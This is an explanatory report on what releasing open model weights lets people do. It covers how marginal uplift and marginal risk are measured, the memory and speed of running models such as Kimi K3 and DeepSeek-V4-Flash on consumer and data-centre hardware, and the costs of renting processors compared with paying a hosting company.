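# How Much Released Model Weights Change What People Can Do

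## What a weight release gives and how uplift is measured

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1 or Alibaba's Qwen, is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone may download and run it. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, keeps the weights private and lets people use the model through an app or an API, an interface through which other programs send it requests. The 2026 dispute over whether developers should publish the weights of their strongest models depends largely on what a person with the weights can do that the same person could not have done anyway.

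### Weights, tokens and inference

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it uses its weights and the text so far to calculate a probability for every possible next token, then adds one token to the text. Running a trained model in this way is called inference, and companies that sell it usually charge by the million tokens. The weights are a file of numbers, and using them requires software that loads them into the memory of a suitable computer and carries out the calculation.

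Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on new examples, such as text in a language missing from the original training data. This is called fine-tuning, and it takes far less data and computing power than training from scratch. Developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to guide. Releasing the weights lets people who could never have paid for that development use and adapt the model.

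The word "open" is used for several kinds of release. Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access, from models that nobody outside the company can use, through apps, APIs and APIs that allow fine-tuning, to downloadable weights and then weights, data and code that anyone may use without restriction. Most models that people call open source are only open-weight, meaning that the developer releases the weights but not the training data or code. The licence may also restrict use, as Meta's does for Llama.

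### What a download gives that an API does not

Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own machine can keep their prompts there, while someone who uses a closed model sends every prompt to the company that runs it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists this as one of five properties that distinguish open models, and says it matters in health care and finance, where confidentiality or regulation limits where data may go.

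A local copy also has no quota, so its owner can generate as many tokens as their hardware and electricity budget allow. An API provider can cap requests, charge per token, close accounts, or refuse users from some countries.

Anyone with a model's weights can modify it more freely than most closed developers permit. They can compress it, cut parts out of it, merge it with another model or fine-tune it on any data. They can also undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on widely available weights that users also get around the safeguards of closed models, with cleverly worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning through an API. However, it judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer such safeguards overall.

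A weight release is also permanent. Meta gave its first LLaMA model in early 2023 only to researchers who accepted a licence, but the weights leaked to the public within weeks. The French company Mistral published its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. A site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, can delete its copy, and Bengio and colleagues think that this stops many casual wrongdoers, but it does not affect copies that people have already saved. Permanence helps researchers, who can repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model if they have the weights, whereas a company may retire or alter a closed model without notice. However, a developer who discovers a flaw in released weights cannot make anyone install the correction.

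Finally, the developer does not see what people do with the model. If it runs on a private computer, nobody else is watching either. But a company that sells access to hosted copies knows which models its customers use, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers could work with such companies on some monitoring. NTIA adds that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where legal takedown demands have more effect.

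### Release and access

*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes what a release permits from what people can do with it. It uses "release" for whether a component such as the weights is available and to whom, and "access" for the practical needs a person must meet before the component is useful to them.

Their figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, show how much the two can differ. Anyone could download the weights. In early 2025, running them on one's own premises took at least eight Nvidia H100 processors, even with the weights stored at reduced precision. The processors cost about $200,000, before servers and power. A hosting company's customer could use the same model for $5 per million tokens read and $16 per million written. Almost anyone could therefore use the model through a host, but it was out of reach for a person who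 insisted on privacy.

Solaiman and colleagues sort the variables of access under three headings:

- Resourcing is the cost of hardware or rented machines, of storage, of inference and of adapting the model.
- Technical usability takes in the interface, the availability of an API, the free tools and courses, the skill a user needs, the speed of the answers, and any restrictions by age or region.
- Utility is what the model offers a given user once it runs, such as the languages it handles well, whether it accepts images, how much text it can take in at once, and how recent its training data are.

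The same headings apply to closed models, and a closed model is often more accessible by these measures. It has a polished chat page, often with some free use, and users don't need to supply hardware or install anything.

Access also changes after release, even if the developer does nothing. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, distinguishes four kinds of user. Ordinary users run the weights unchanged, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can rework a whole model, and well-resourced actors have means comparable to a developer's. But a professional team can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An estimate of what users can do that considers only their own skill and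 budget will therefore be too low when someone else has already done the difficult work and published it.

### Marginal uplift

Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with some resource than without it. For a weight release the useful quantity is narrower, and a difference of two probabilities expresses it:

Marginal uplift = P(success | person, resources, released model) − P(success | same person and resources, best alternative)

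Here P(success | …) is the chance that the person completes the task under the stated conditions. The task, person, money and time are the same in both cases. The only difference is whether the person has the released model or the best alternative they could have used without it. The formula applies to both beneficial and harmful tasks, such as cancer research and fraud.

A hypothetical schoolteacher who cannot program wants software that assigns 400 pupils to exam rooms without clashes, and has a laptop, twenty dollars and one weekend. Success means a valid plan by Sunday night. In this example, 10 in 100 such teachers would succeed with a search engine, 57 with a closed model, and 60 with a newly released open model used through a hosting company.

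| Comparison | Chance without the release | Chance with it | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine | 10% | 60% | 50 points |
| Closed model | 57% | 60% | 3 points |

The marginal uplift is 3 points, because the closed model is the best alternative. The 50-point gain from adding AI to a search engine is also real, but the teacher could have had nearly all of it without the release.

Now suppose the school forbids staff to send pupils' names to any outside company. That rules out both the closed model and the hosted copy. The teacher has to run the weights on the laptop, which has room only for a small and heavily compressed version, and the chance of success drops to 35%. The best alternative is now the search engine, so the marginal uplift is 25 points, much larger than before even though the teacher is much less likely to succeed. If an older open model would have fitted on the same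 laptop and given a 30% chance, the marginal uplift from the same weights would be only 5 points.

A closed model may refuse to help with a harmful task. Unless the person knows how to get around the refusal, the closed model is then a poor alternative, and the marginal uplift from an open model is larger. Two analysts who agree on everything else can therefore reach opposite conclusions about uplift if one trusts the safeguards of closed models and the other does not.

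NTIA similarly counts a risk or benefit of open weights as marginal only if it is greater than that of comparable closed-weight models, greater than that of other technology such as search engines and smaller models, and additional to what already released weights make possible. The agency adds that distributing an unsafe open model is not wise just because equally unsafe systems exist.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, measure uplift by dividing performance with AI by performance without it, whereas the formula above subtracts. A ratio has no units, so it is easy to compare across tasks, but it hides the size of the change. A rise from 10% to 60% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.6% both give a ratio of 6, but among 1,000 people who try, the first means 500 additional successes and the second means 5. When nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite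 whether one person succeeds with it or everyone does. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, though in a small trial it may reflect one lucky participant. Subtraction also has a weakness, since an increase of half a percentage point looks negligible but would not be if the task were to cause a mass-casualty attack.

"Uplift" has no settled definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists four leading organisations that use it in four ways: the research institute RAND for any gain in human performance, the UK's AI Safety Institute for help to people who intend harm, Anthropic for help with weapons of mass destruction, without stating a method, and OpenAI, when it uses the term at all, for changes between versions of a model. The word also implies an improvement,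 but Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, point out that some trials find none. People may do worse with a new model if they rely on it for work they would have done better by themselves, although in principle it cannot hurt, because they still have all their old tools.

A larger difficulty is the choice of control group, the participants who work without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend giving this group search engines and other ordinary tools but no AI. Such a trial measures the 50 points in the teacher's case. Measuring the 3 points requires another group with a closed model or an older open one. Even the group without AI is hard to arrange now that search engines have AI built in. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, describes the common remedy of limiting the control group to online resources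 as they stood in 2023. This cleanly measures what AI has added since 2023 but overstates the effect of any single release on people who already have other models.

A moving baseline has the opposite fault. It compares each release only with the one before, so eight releases that each add 5 points would take a person from 10% to 50% without any measurement showing an uplift above 5 points. Bengio and colleagues similarly warn that each increase in risk may look acceptable while the total becomes substantial. Because fixed and moving baselines measure different things, an uplift figure is of little use unless its author says which one it uses.

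### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal uplift concerns one person and one task. Whether society is worse off also depends on how many people try, what obstacles they face, and how much damage each success does. To address this wider question, Kapoor and colleagues define marginal risk as the additional risk from deliberate misuse that open models create beyond closed models and existing technology. They ask anyone who claims such a risk to go through six steps.

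1. Identify the threat. The analyst names the misuse, the people who would commit it and their means, since a lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open models. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before AI could.
3. Describe the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters, laws and the removal of content by online platforms.
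4. Produce evidence of marginal risk, meaning evidence that open models do something that older tools and closed models do not, or that they defeat the existing defences.
5. Judge how easily defenders could respond with new or improved measures, some of which may themselves use open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, for instance about how fast models will improve or costs will fall.

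The uplift formula accounts for the defences in steps 3 and 5 only if the definition of success includes getting past them. For example, a model may greatly raise the chance that a fraudster writes a convincing email but hardly change the chance that the fraudster receives money, if filters catch the message either way.

Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. In the first case, attackers had long had automatic tools, defenders could use the same models with better access to their own systems, and the team knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. Keeping a model closed also offered no obvious protection, because asking it to find a flaw in code is usually legitimate. When the team showed ChatGPT and the open Llama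 2 the same code with a recently disclosed flaw, both found it. In the second case, open image models ran on a phone or a laptop, and users could fine-tune them on a particular person and share the result with others, who needed no skill to use it. Closed image models had guardrails against this, and real victims had already come forward.

Kapoor and colleagues then scored seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, against the six steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. The studies were good at naming threats but weak on evidence of marginal risk. Four offered none, two offered some, and only a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step in full. A 2023 study of pandemic pathogens did not compare the model's help with what the internet already provides. One on disinformation showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the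 cost of spreading it, which probably matters more. Kapoor and colleagues argued that none of the six, taken alone, could show that open models had increased the risk, though they did not call the studies wrong.

This was the evidence as of February 2024. The low rating for vulnerability detection rested on an explicit assumption that better models would not greatly shift the balance between attack and defence, so it is no guide to the models of 2026. Tse and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that most evaluations still do not systematically compare open models with existing tools and closed models, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) likewise treats the added risk over closed models as unknown. The framework also does not settle whether to release a model, because it does not weigh risks against benefits and cannot account for dangers that nobody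 has yet thought of.

### From a download to a result

There are five steps between the publication of a model's weights and a change in someone's chance of success. The person has to obtain the weights, or a version that someone else has altered. They have to run the model, on their own hardware or somebody else's. They have to operate it, using software, tools and skill to turn its output into finished work. They may modify it if the published version refuses the task or does it badly. The last step is to compare the result with what the same person would have achieved with the best alternative, which for many people is a closed model, since the best open models still trail the best closed ones. The first four steps determine the first probability in the formula, and the comparison gives the second.

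## Running a large model on your own hardware

Running a downloaded model requires a computer that can hold the weights and read them quickly. Two short calculations give a fair estimate of the hardware needed. They show why a gaming laptop can run some open-weight models at a comfortable speed, while Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, requires at least eight of Nvidia's largest data-centre processors.

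### How much memory a model needs

Developers state a model's size as its number of parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. A computer stores each parameter in a certain number of bits, and there are eight bits in a byte:

Memory for the weights (bytes) = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 35 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 16 bits per parameter, a common format, and 17.5 GB at 4 bits. As a rule of thumb, a gigabyte holds two billion parameters at 4 bits.

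The kind of memory matters as well as the amount. Graphics processors (GPUs) do most AI calculation, and each has its own fast memory: 8 GB in a mid-range gaming laptop, 32 GB in Nvidia's top gaming card (the RTX 5090) and 141 GB in a data-centre chip (the H200). The computer's main memory, which the ordinary processor (CPU) uses, is cheaper and usually larger, but many times slower.

The machine also needs working memory for the text. A model stores intermediate results for every token it has read or written, so that it need not recalculate them at each step. This store, the KV cache, grows with the length of the text and the number of conversations the machine handles at once. In *Multi-GPU MoE Inference with Adaptive Expert Offloading*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a Chinese model with 284 billion parameters, onto eight small data-centre GPUs. They had about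 5.9 GB left over, enough for 124,000 tokens, or roughly 48 KB per token. At that rate, a coding session of 60,000 tokens would need about 3 GB, and eight such sessions at once about 23 GB.

Quantization reduces the memory a model needs by rounding each weight to one of a smaller set of values, which takes fewer bits to store. The model can still work after this rounding, much as a photograph can lose most of its colours and stay recognisable. In the 4-bit format that Kimi K3 uses, each weight is stored as one of 16 values, and every group of 32 weights shares an 8-bit scale that stretches or shrinks those values to suit the group. Including the scales, the format uses 4.25 bits per weight.

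Moderate rounding reduces quality only slightly. Yang and Armour (2026) tested 86 open-weight models on seven benchmarks in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*. The 8-bit versions that developers had published used about a quarter less GPU energy than the 16-bit originals, with no measurable change in the overall score. Quality falls further as the number of bits decreases, and the loss at 4 bits or fewer depends partly on whether the developer prepared the model for rounding. Moonshot prepared Kimi K3 by simulating the 4-bit format during the later stages of training so that the model could adapt to it.

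### How fast it can run

To write one token, a processor has to read from memory every weight that the token uses. The rate at which it can read, the memory bandwidth, therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of active weights per token

*FreeToken* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) puts the bandwidth of a consumer PC's main memory at about 50 GB per second for the older DDR4 type and 80 to 90 GB per second for DDR5. The memory on a high-end gaming GPU delivers 1,000 to 1,800 GB per second.

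In a conventional ("dense") model, generating each token uses every weight. Llama 3.1 405B, whose costs Solaiman and colleagues worked out, is a dense model. At 4 bits it takes up about 203 GB, and a PC that reads all of it from DDR5 memory would need more than two seconds per token. Adding main memory would let the owner load the model, but it would still run too slowly to be usable.

A mixture-of-experts model avoids reading most of its weights for each token. Like other language models, it passes each token through a stack of layers, but most of its layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 256 experts in each of its 43 layers and activates six of them at a time, so it uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, those 13 billion take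 up about 6.5 GB, so the same PC could produce up to 13 tokens per second from main memory alone.

A mixture-of-experts design does not reduce the memory a model needs, because the next token may use any of the experts and the machine must keep them all available. Such a model is large to store but runs quickly for its size, so it suits a computer with plenty of slow memory and a little fast memory.

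The formula gives an upper limit, and real machines fall below it when computation or communication between chips takes time. The limit also applies to one request at a time. A server that handles many requests together can read each weight once and use it for several users' tokens, so its total output may be far higher than the limit for a single user. Speculative decoding gets the same benefit within one request by having a small model draft several tokens ahead, which the large model then checks in a single pass.

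### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, and 4-bit weights. The memory formula gives 1.4 TB, but the published files take up about 1.56 TB because only part of the model is in 4 bits. The inventory of weight arrays for *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a converted copy of the model on Hugging Face, shows that only the experts are in 4 bits. The attention weights, which relate each token to the text before it, and several smaller parts have higher precision.

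The dimensions on the model card explain the difference almost exactly. They imply about 2.72 trillion parameters in the experts, which take up 1.45 TB at 4.25 bits each. About 55 billion other parameters, at 16 bits each, add 0.11 TB.

Some publications, including the FreeToken paper, give a much smaller size of 594 GB. That cannot be the size of the model Moonshot released, because 594 GB would hold only about 1.2 trillion parameters at 4 bits. Moonshot's card does not state a file size, but *Kimi K3 GGUF*, another converted copy, lists Moonshot's original files at 1,453.8 GiB (1,561 GB).

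The smaller number probably comes from Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed versions of open models. Its guide, *Kimi K3*, lists 1.56 TB for the full model and 594 GB for a version it calls 1-bit, though that version averages about 1.7 bits per parameter. Unsloth reports a "top-1 accuracy" of about 78.9% for this version, which normally means how often the compressed model's likeliest next token matches the original's. On that definition, about one token in five differs, though a different token isn't necessarily an error, because a sentence can often continue in several good ways. The change is still much larger than the one from the 8-bit rounding that Yang and Armour tested, so a benchmark score for Kimi K3 may not hold for the 594 GB version.

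Eight GPUs with 192 GB each, such as Nvidia's B200, have 1,536 GB in total, which is 25 GB too little for Kimi K3's weights, and context takes more memory. GPUs usually come eight to a server, so running the model on B200s takes two servers with 16 GPUs. Eight of the newer B300s, which have 288 GB each, are enough, though *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the team behind vLLM, a free program for running models on servers, says the model "can barely fit" on them. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a setup recipe from just before the release, estimated a minimum of 1,680 GB of GPU memory, more than the 1,128 GB in a server with eight H200s.

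In July 2026, a user with two such H200 servers, 16 GPUs in all, posted a report on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. The user first tried vLLM, but a fault in the version for Kimi K3 loaded about 130 GB of weights onto each GPU instead of the expected 98 GB, leaving too little memory to process a useful amount of text. SGLang, another free program, put 102.75 GB on each GPU and worked after two configuration fixes, one for the network connection between the servers and one for a folder that all 16 processes tried to write to at once. Starting the model then took 13 minutes.

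A single request ran at 16.8 tokens per second. With 54 requests at once, the total rose to about 147 tokens per second, but the typical wait for a 512-token answer rose from 28 seconds to 60. The servers had room for about 309,000 tokens of context, so 54 simultaneous users would have had fewer than 6,000 each. Kimi K3 can in principle take in a million tokens, but this installation could not have held a text that long.

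In theory, these servers could generate far more than 16.8 tokens per second. Each token requires reading about 137 GB of weights, made up of 26 GB of expert weights and 111 GB of higher-precision weights. Sixteen H200s can together read about 77,000 GB per second, enough for about 560 tokens per second. The user blamed the gap on the H200's lack of circuits for the 4-bit format, which forces it to convert the weights as it runs. The vLLM team's results support this explanation. Eight newer GB300 processors, which handle the format directly, gave a single user 111 tokens per second, and 16 gave 118. With speculative decoding, those speeds rose to 331 and 370.

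Moonshot AI recommends running the model on at least 64 processors, although eight can serve one person at 111 tokens per second. The company explains in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that inference becomes more efficient when more processors share a fast connection. When the model is divided across eight GB300s with 288 GB each, the weights fill about two thirds of the memory, and all the users' contexts share the rest. Across 64, the weights would fill less than a tenth. The extra room lets the operator serve many more people at once, and with more tokens in progress, each expert is applied to more tokens every time a processor reads it.

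When the experts are spread over many chips, each token's data must travel to whichever chips hold its experts. The vLLM team notes that the network can then limit the speed each user sees, so the processors need a fast connection. Moonshot's figure is therefore advice for a company with many customers. One person or a small office can manage with eight suitable processors, though each token will cost much more.

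### How FreeToken runs a model that does not fit

Most people who want to run a model at home have one GPU, and its memory is too small for the larger open models. Programs such as llama.cpp and Ollama therefore split the model between GPU memory and main memory when they load it, and the CPU runs the part in main memory. In a mixture-of-experts model, the choice of experts (the subnetworks used) changes with every token, but the split stays fixed. As a result, the GPU is often idle while the CPU runs the experts a token needs.

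FreeToken, which Yang and colleagues released in August 2026, moves experts while the model runs. It keeps the complete set in main memory and caches recently used experts in the GPU's spare memory. The parts of the model that every token needs stay on the GPU.

Reading a prompt puts different demands on this arrangement than writing an answer, because a prompt's thousands of tokens together use nearly every expert in every layer, so all the experts must pass through the GPU. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this means moving about 140 GB over the PCIe link between main memory and the GPU. The transfer takes about two seconds on a PC with an RTX 5090, five on one with the older RTX 4090, and ten or more on a typical laptop. FreeToken avoids part of the delay by loading the next layer's experts while the GPU processes the current layer. When Yang and colleagues turned this overlap off, prompt reading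 slowed by 19% to 26%.

While the model generates text, each token uses only a few experts per layer, and neighbouring tokens tend to use the same ones. FreeToken keeps the most recently used experts in a cache on the GPU. On an RTX 5090, the cache had room for 11% of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's experts, but 61% of the experts the model needed were already in it. With llama.cpp's fixed division and a cache of the same size, the figure would have been 11%.

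For each missing expert, FreeToken can either copy the weights to the GPU or have the CPU do the calculation where the weights already are. Both options read from the same main memory. Suppose main memory can supply B_H gigabytes per second and the link can carry B_P. A full link leaves B_H − B_P for the CPU. If m experts are missing and the program copies q of them, the two jobs finish together when

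q ÷ B_P = (m − q) ÷ (B_H − B_P), which gives q = m × B_P ÷ B_H

FreeToken measures the speeds of the link and main memory on the owner's machine and splits the work accordingly. On a desktop PC with an RTX 5090, the link ran at 49 GB per second and main memory at 53.8, so the best choice was to copy about nine in ten of the missing experts. On a laptop with an RTX 4060, the link ran at only 11.8 GB per second and main memory at 47.5, so the best choice was for the CPU to calculate three in four. The method does not skip or approximate any expert, so it does not make the model's answers worse.

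The table compares the resulting speeds with the maximum speed the formula would give if the machine had to read all active weights from main memory. All three models were in 4-bit formats.

| Model | Active parameters | Machine | Ceiling from main memory alone | FreeToken's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (35 billion parameters) | 3 billion | Laptop, RTX 4060 with 8 GB | 32 tokens/s | 39.3 tokens/s |
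| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284 billion) | 13 billion | RTX 5090 with 32 GB | 12 tokens/s | 22–25 tokens/s |
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion) | 40 billion | Workstation, RTX PRO 6000 with 96 GB | 9 tokens/s | 14.9 tokens/s |

In each case, the GPU cache made the machine faster than its main memory alone would have allowed. On the workstation, FreeToken ran twice as fast as llama.cpp, which reached 7.3 tokens per second with the same weights. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FreeToken was 1.5 to 1.9 times as fast as the best competing program.

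These measurements come from the system's own developers. The laptop had 32 GB of main memory, which is common, but the RTX 5090 machine had about 190 GB and the workstation about 550 GB, more than most computers have. The RTX 5090 results in the table come from a rented server, which Yang and colleagues limited to a few processor threads so that it would behave like a home PC. To check this substitute, they ran a coding test on a real desktop with 192 GB of main memory, where FreeToken was only 4% slower.

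### Why speed matters for agents

An adult reads about four words per second, so any of these models would answer a person in a chat faster than they could read. But an AI agent works through a task in a loop, writing out its reasoning, running commands and writing code. Nobody waits to read most of what it writes, so the model's speed determines how long the task takes.

Suppose an agent needs to write 10 million tokens to finish a large project. At 25 tokens per second, the top speed for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the RTX 5090, this takes 400,000 seconds, or about 4.6 days of continuous running. At 111 tokens per second it would take 25 hours, and at 370 about seven and a half hours. Someone who expects several failed attempts before a success may have time for seven hours per attempt but not five days. Yang and colleagues cite a median speed of 33 tokens per second for Codex, OpenAI's coding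 agent, in records of actual use, so one agent on a good gaming PC is not dramatically slower than one on a commercial service. The larger difference is that a customer of the service can start fifty agents at once, if the budget allows, while the PC has to divide its speed among them.

Agents also have to read a lot of text, since every tool result adds more, and agent programs often delete old tool results or earlier reasoning to save space. Some models, including Kimi K3, summarise the text so far in a running state that cannot be partly undone, so after a deletion the computer must return to an earlier saved state and reread the text from that point. For this kind of work, an RTX 5090 calculates at about a fifth of the speed of an H100 and a tenth of the speed of a B200, and rereading a long text can take it tens of seconds. FreeToken reduces this rereading by saving the state at the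 points where agent programs usually cut text, such as the start of a tool result.

Long pauses can also stop an agent. OpenClaw, a popular agent program, times out after 120 seconds without a response, and Anthropic's Claude Code after about ten minutes. In tests on the RTX 5090, the longest wait for a first token was 232 seconds with llama.cpp, 179 with Ollama, 946 with KTransformers and under 44 with FreeToken. So a model that runs adequately for chat may be useless for agent work on the same computer if the software handles long texts badly.

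### What each kind of machine can run

| Machine | Memory | Largest model with a measured speed | Speed for one user | Time for 10 million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming laptop | 8 GB GPU, 32 GB main | 35 billion parameters | 39 tokens/s | 2.9 days |
| Gaming PC with extra memory | 32 GB GPU, about 190 GB main | 284 billion | 22–25 tokens/s | 4.6–5.3 days |
| Workstation with one GPU | 96 GB GPU, about 550 GB main | 753 billion | 15 tokens/s | 7.8 days |
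| Two servers, 16 H200s | 2,256 GB GPU | 2.8 trillion | 17 tokens/s | 6.9 days |
| One server, 8 GB300s | 2,304 GB GPU | 2.8 trillion | 111 tokens/s | 25 hours |

The first three rows depend on the mixture-of-experts design. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model, is just over half the size of GLM-5.2 but would run at about one token per second from the workstation's main memory.

Of the graphics cards used in the smaller machines, Nvidia's RTX 5090 launched at $1,999 in January 2025, and the RTX PRO 6000 sold for roughly four times as much that year. Neither price includes the rest of the computer, and the large main memory that these results require adds substantially to the cost. Zheng and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that memory prices were rising, so the 2025 prices are better treated as a minimum.

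The best available cost figures for Kimi K3 are rough estimates by users in another discussion on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page. One user estimated that new H100s cost $25,000 to $30,000 each, so 22 of them, enough to hold the weights and some context, would cost $550,000 to $660,000 before servers and networking. Another guessed $1 million to $1.5 million for a complete cluster, and a third thought that even used GPUs would cost at least $350,000.

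The cheapest proposal was about $100,000 for 16 DGX Sparks, small Nvidia desktop computers with 128 GB of memory each. Together they could hold the weights, but their memory is slow by data-centre standards, at about 273 GB per second. By the speed formula, the 16 machines could generate at most 32 tokens per second, even with perfect coordination. The user who proposed them had not yet run the model that way.

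Compression brings the largest models closer to what ordinary buyers can run, but not quite within reach. Unsloth's 594 GB version of Kimi K3 would fill nearly all the memory of the workstation in the table. It is about as large as the complete files of an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2.6, which has one trillion parameters and takes up 610 GB, according to Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6*. In Unsloth's demonstration, *1-bit Kimi K3 vs Claude Opus 5 vs GPT 5.6*, the compressed version ran at 36 tokens per second on four B200s, which are still data-centre hardware.

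Models have also been growing, which can cancel out software improvements within months. DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up about 156 GB and fits in a PC with 192 GB of main memory. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, takes up about 510 GB, according to Zheng and colleagues, which is too much for that PC. Its owner can keep using the older model indefinitely but needs a workstation for the new one. Zheng and colleagues observe that such demands lead many users to use open-weight models only through companies that host them.

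## Renting hardware or paying someone else to host the model

Someone who cannot run a large open-weight model at home can rent graphics processors from a cloud company, copy the weights onto them and run the model there. They can also buy tokens from a host, a company such as DeepInfra or Together AI that already runs a copy. A renter pays by the hour, even when the processors are idle. A host spreads its processors over many customers and charges each one for the tokens they use, so using a host is much cheaper for most people.

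The cloud company CoreWeave offers a mixture of renting and hosting. The customer uploads the weights, and CoreWeave runs them on processors reserved for that customer and charges by the processor-hour. The customer avoids most of the setup work but still pays for idle hours, as other renters do. For Kimi K3, the customer has to reserve at least eight GB300s.

### What hosts charge

Moonshot AI charges $3 per million input tokens (the text the model reads) and $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3. Cached input, which the server processed recently and can reuse, costs $0.30 per million tokens. The cloud company DigitalOcean sells the model at the same input and output prices, according to *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run* (Dugan, 2026), an article on its own site.

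At these prices, an agent project with 10 million output tokens costs $150 for output. Input usually costs more, because an agent sends its accumulated text back to the model at every step. Suppose output makes up 1% of all tokens and 95% of the input comes from the cache, the rate CoreWeave sustained in its own tests of agent work. The project then uses 990 million input tokens, which cost about $430. The total is about $580, or $0.58 per million tokens, counting both input and output.

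List prices are a rough guide to the cost of a job, since some models use far more tokens than others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026) compares the cost of running one standard set of tests, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Kimi K3's output price was half that of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol, but Kimi K3 generated about 130 million tokens on the tests, compared with a median of 63 million for other models. The full set cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, 29% less than the $3,443 it cost with GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost $712 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model about a quarter of Kimi K3's size.

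### What a cluster costs to rent

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) tracks the rates that cloud companies post. In early November 2026, the median on-demand price was $9.32 an hour for a B300, $7.99 for a B200 and $4.61 for an H200. Customers who committed for a longer period paid less, with a median of $5.02 an hour for a B300. At these prices, eight B300s, the fewest that can hold Kimi K3, cost about $75 an hour on demand or $40 with a longer commitment.

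In October the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz said those rates had risen 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200 since January, as Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported. The research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% in November, according to IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. Availability is also a problem. Sarı could confirm that a B300 was in stock for only 10% of listings, although the other 90% include listings whose stock is unknown.

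Older processors cost less per hour but can cost much more per token. In SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, an H200, which has to convert Kimi K3's 4-bit weights as it runs, handles 70 tokens per second at $4.85 per million tokens. A GB300 in a rack of 72 costs between $0.05 and $0.22 per million, depending on how fast each user's answer has to arrive.

### The break-even for Kimi K3

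Renting pays once the cluster produces enough tokens per hour to cover its rent at the host's price:

Break-even tokens per hour = hourly rent ÷ hosted price per token

Eight B300s rented on demand cost $74.56 an hour. Counting output only, they would have to write about 5 million tokens an hour, or 1,380 per second without a pause, to break even with a price of $15 per million tokens. At the reserved rate, break-even drops to about 740 tokens per second. Dugan got a similar answer in July for eight AMD processors at $4.76 an hour each, which was 700 tokens per second, or 1.8 billion a month.

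Renting hardware costs a single user far more than paying a host. If GB300s rent for the same as B300s, a single user pays $187 per million output tokens at the 111 tokens per second that the vLLM team measured, and $63 at the 331 it reached with speculative decoding. In Dugan's example, a heavy user consumes 50 million output tokens a month, for which a host charges at most $750. The reserved cluster costs $27,800 a month, nearly 40 times as much. Dugan estimates that renting starts to make sense at about 40 such users, or one person directing 40 agents.

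This comparison leaves out input tokens, which hosts also charge for. Lambda, a company that rents out GPUs, ran Kimi K3 on 16 B200s with 32 requests at a time, each with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 2,048. The cluster wrote 298 tokens per second in total. At that rate, it would read 4.3 million tokens and write 1.07 million in an hour. A host would charge $29 for those tokens, while renting the cluster for the hour would cost $128 at Sarı's median rate.

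SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives an example at the other extreme, where renting is cheaper. With coding agents as the workload and each user receiving 50 tokens per second, one B300 handled 6,083 tokens per second, counting both input and output. At that rate, eight processors would handle 175 million tokens an hour. A host would charge about $102 for those tokens at the $0.58 per million worked out above, while renting the processors for the hour costs $75.

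| How the cluster is used | Rent for one hour | Hosted price of the same tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One user, eight GB300s | $75 | $6 (output only) |
| One user, with speculative decoding | $75 | $18 (output only) |
| 32 requests at once, 16 B200s, new text in every prompt | $128 | $29 |
| Coding agents at full load, eight B300s | $75 | $102 |

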